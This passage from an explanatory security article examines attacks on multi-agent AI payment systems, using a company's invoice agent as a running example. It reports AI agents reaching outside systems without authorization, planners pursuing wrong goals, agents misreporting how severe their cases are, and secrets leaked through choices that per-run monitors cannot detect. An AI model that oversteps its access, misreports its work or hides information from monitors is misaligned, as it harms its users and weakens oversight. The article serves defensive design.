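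Dana's company can reduce these leaks. The gateway can give outsiders the same reply whether a rule refused a request or a tool failed, limit the number of attempts, and send all the week's payments at a fixed time. Each measure makes the system slower or harder to debug, so they are most worthwhile where the secret is valuable and an outsider can see the agent's behaviour.

### Breaking into the components that everyone trusts

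Moving trust out of the language model concentrates it in other software. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lists what an attacker must not control in such a design, including the identity provider, the policy decision point, the gateway, the signed rules, the approval service and the audit store. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, treats an attacker inside this shared infrastructure as a separate threat. It also warns that a component that monitors everything gathers a lot of sensitive data and control.

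In the combined design for Dana's payments, the consequences would vary with the component.

| What the attacker controls | What they can do | What can still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter or its host | Ignore the plan and the labels | The gateway, if it runs on another machine |
| The token service | Write account B into a valid token | The gateway, if it looks up the supplier's account itself |
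| The token signing key | Forge tokens without leaving a trace at the token service | The gateway's check against the registered plan and the supplier file |
| The server that issues workload identities | Pose as any component, including the planner | The company's payment rules |
| The gateway | Use the bank's credential directly and write false log entries | Limits that the bank enforces |

The gateway is the most damaging component to have compromised, because it holds the credential that the bank accepts. Having it repeat the token service's lookup forces an attacker to break into two components to pay account B, as long as nobody can edit the supplier file that the gateway and token service both read. Keeping the signing key in hardware prevents its theft, but an attacker who controls the token service can still use it.

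The most useful protection against a compromised gateway is outside the company, at its bank. The bank can keep its own list of approved payees, enforce a daily limit and require a second person to approve additions to the list. These safeguards are much older than AI agents, and they work even if an attacker controls every computer in Dana's office, provided that the second person approves from a device the attacker doesn't control.

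### A planner that pursues its own ends

Splitting the agent protects the planner from hostile data but does not make the planner itself trustworthy. A model could write a harmful plan from a clean request because its training gave it the wrong goal or because it found an unintended shortcut. The interpreter would then run that plan exactly as written, and the registry would protect the plan from changes. CaMeL gets full marks for instruction integrity only on the assumption that its planner tries to do what the user asked.

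In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had reached outside organisations' systems without authorization.

Identity controls can still limit what a hostile planner can do. It can write a plan that allows anything, so in the combined design only the company's own rules still limit a step's token. If those rules allow payments only to registered suppliers' accounts on file, up to 25,000 euros a run, the planner can pay the wrong suppliers but can't send money to any other account.

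That limit holds only if the planner has no other route. It should run without tools, an open internet connection or any reachable credentials, including forgotten ones. A separate identity lets an administrator cut off the planner without stopping the rest of the system. In Help Net Security's *Zero trust AI agents demand a different kind of security*, Chris Webber of the security company Teleport recommends running each agent in an environment that starts with no privileges and disappears when the task ends. Teleport sells such a product, but the advice fits the problem because an agent can't build up access over months if nothing survives the task.

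Harm done through permitted actions is harder to stop. The planner could favour one supplier, delay another, or hide information in payment references. Muruaga says his design limits which authority an agent can use and in what combinations, but does not determine whether a permitted action is the right one. A second model could review each plan, but if it is a copy of the first, it may share the same fault. For large payments, a person who knows the suppliers is still a better reviewer.

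### Permitted actions that add up to harm

An agent can cause harm through steps that are each permitted, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it to an outsider. Muruaga's system records the agent's actions in a session and refuses any action that would complete a prohibited combination. He tested it by inserting the attacker's call directly, whether or not the model would have made it. On AgentDojo, the system cut the rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the setting. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in the other.

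Somebody has to list the prohibited combinations of actions, and the record used to check for them covers only one session. A theft of a file's contents spread over two sessions would not be blocked unless the file's label stayed attached to the contents.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic limit. An agent can leak a secret through its choice between permitted actions. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not reveal why she is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and Wednesday when the same slot is a confidential job interview. She is free on both days, so each offer is acceptable, but the choice of day leaks whether she has an interview.

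No monitor that sees one run at a time can detect this kind of leak without raising false alarms, because each run is acceptable on its own. An auditor has to compare runs that differ only in the secret, and none of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed does this. Even a comparison gives only statistical evidence, because models behave somewhat randomly.

Other combinations are easier to catch. In a live test, an agent combined permitted actions and disclosed more than its user had agreed to in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked combinations of actions prevented every such disclosure.

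*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system when they exchange messages. Certifying each agent separately therefore doesn't show that the group is safe.

If five departments at Dana's company each have an invoice agent with a limit of 25,000 euros, the agents can together spend 125,000 euros, which may be more than the account holds. The gateway should keep one total for the bank account and decide requests one at a time, so that two agents can't both spend the last 5,000 euros.

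Agents may also compete with each other. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that misreport how severe their own cases are, with no harmful instruction from anyone. A monitor that tracks only resource use can't detect a false report. If Dana's company paid urgent invoices first, each department's agent might start calling its invoices urgent. The company could instead judge urgency by the due date on the purchase order.

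An agent can also violate rules it doesn't know. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in workflows where each agent knew only its own department's policies. Violations were concentrated where data passed from one department to another. For violations that consisted of combining harmless facts to infer a sensitive one, rates ranged from 15% to 85%. If labels traveled with the data, the receiving department's gateway could enforce the sender's rules, but labels on individual facts don't show what someone could infer by combining them.

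### Agents that nobody has vouched for

The designs so far assume that some authority issues the agents' identities. A supplier's agent or a customer's personal assistant gets its identity from somewhere else or has none. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is exploring ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST adds that consumers will keep handing over their passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

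Yang and colleagues point out that a claim such as "safe if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious" means little in an open system, where anyone can create agents. With 20 honest agents in a vote, an attacker who registers ten more controls a third of the total. The remedy is to count accountable companies or people instead of agents, which requires someone to verify them.

Suppose a supplier's agent tells Dana's agent that the supplier has a new bank account. A certificate might prove that the message came from the supplier's systems, but not that anyone with authority there approved the change, or that the supplier's agent hasn't also read a malicious PDF. Labels don't solve this either, because Dana's company has to rely on the supplier to apply them correctly. Her agent should treat the message as it would an email from a stranger. It can record the request, but the supplier file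 should change only after someone has phoned the supplier to confirm.
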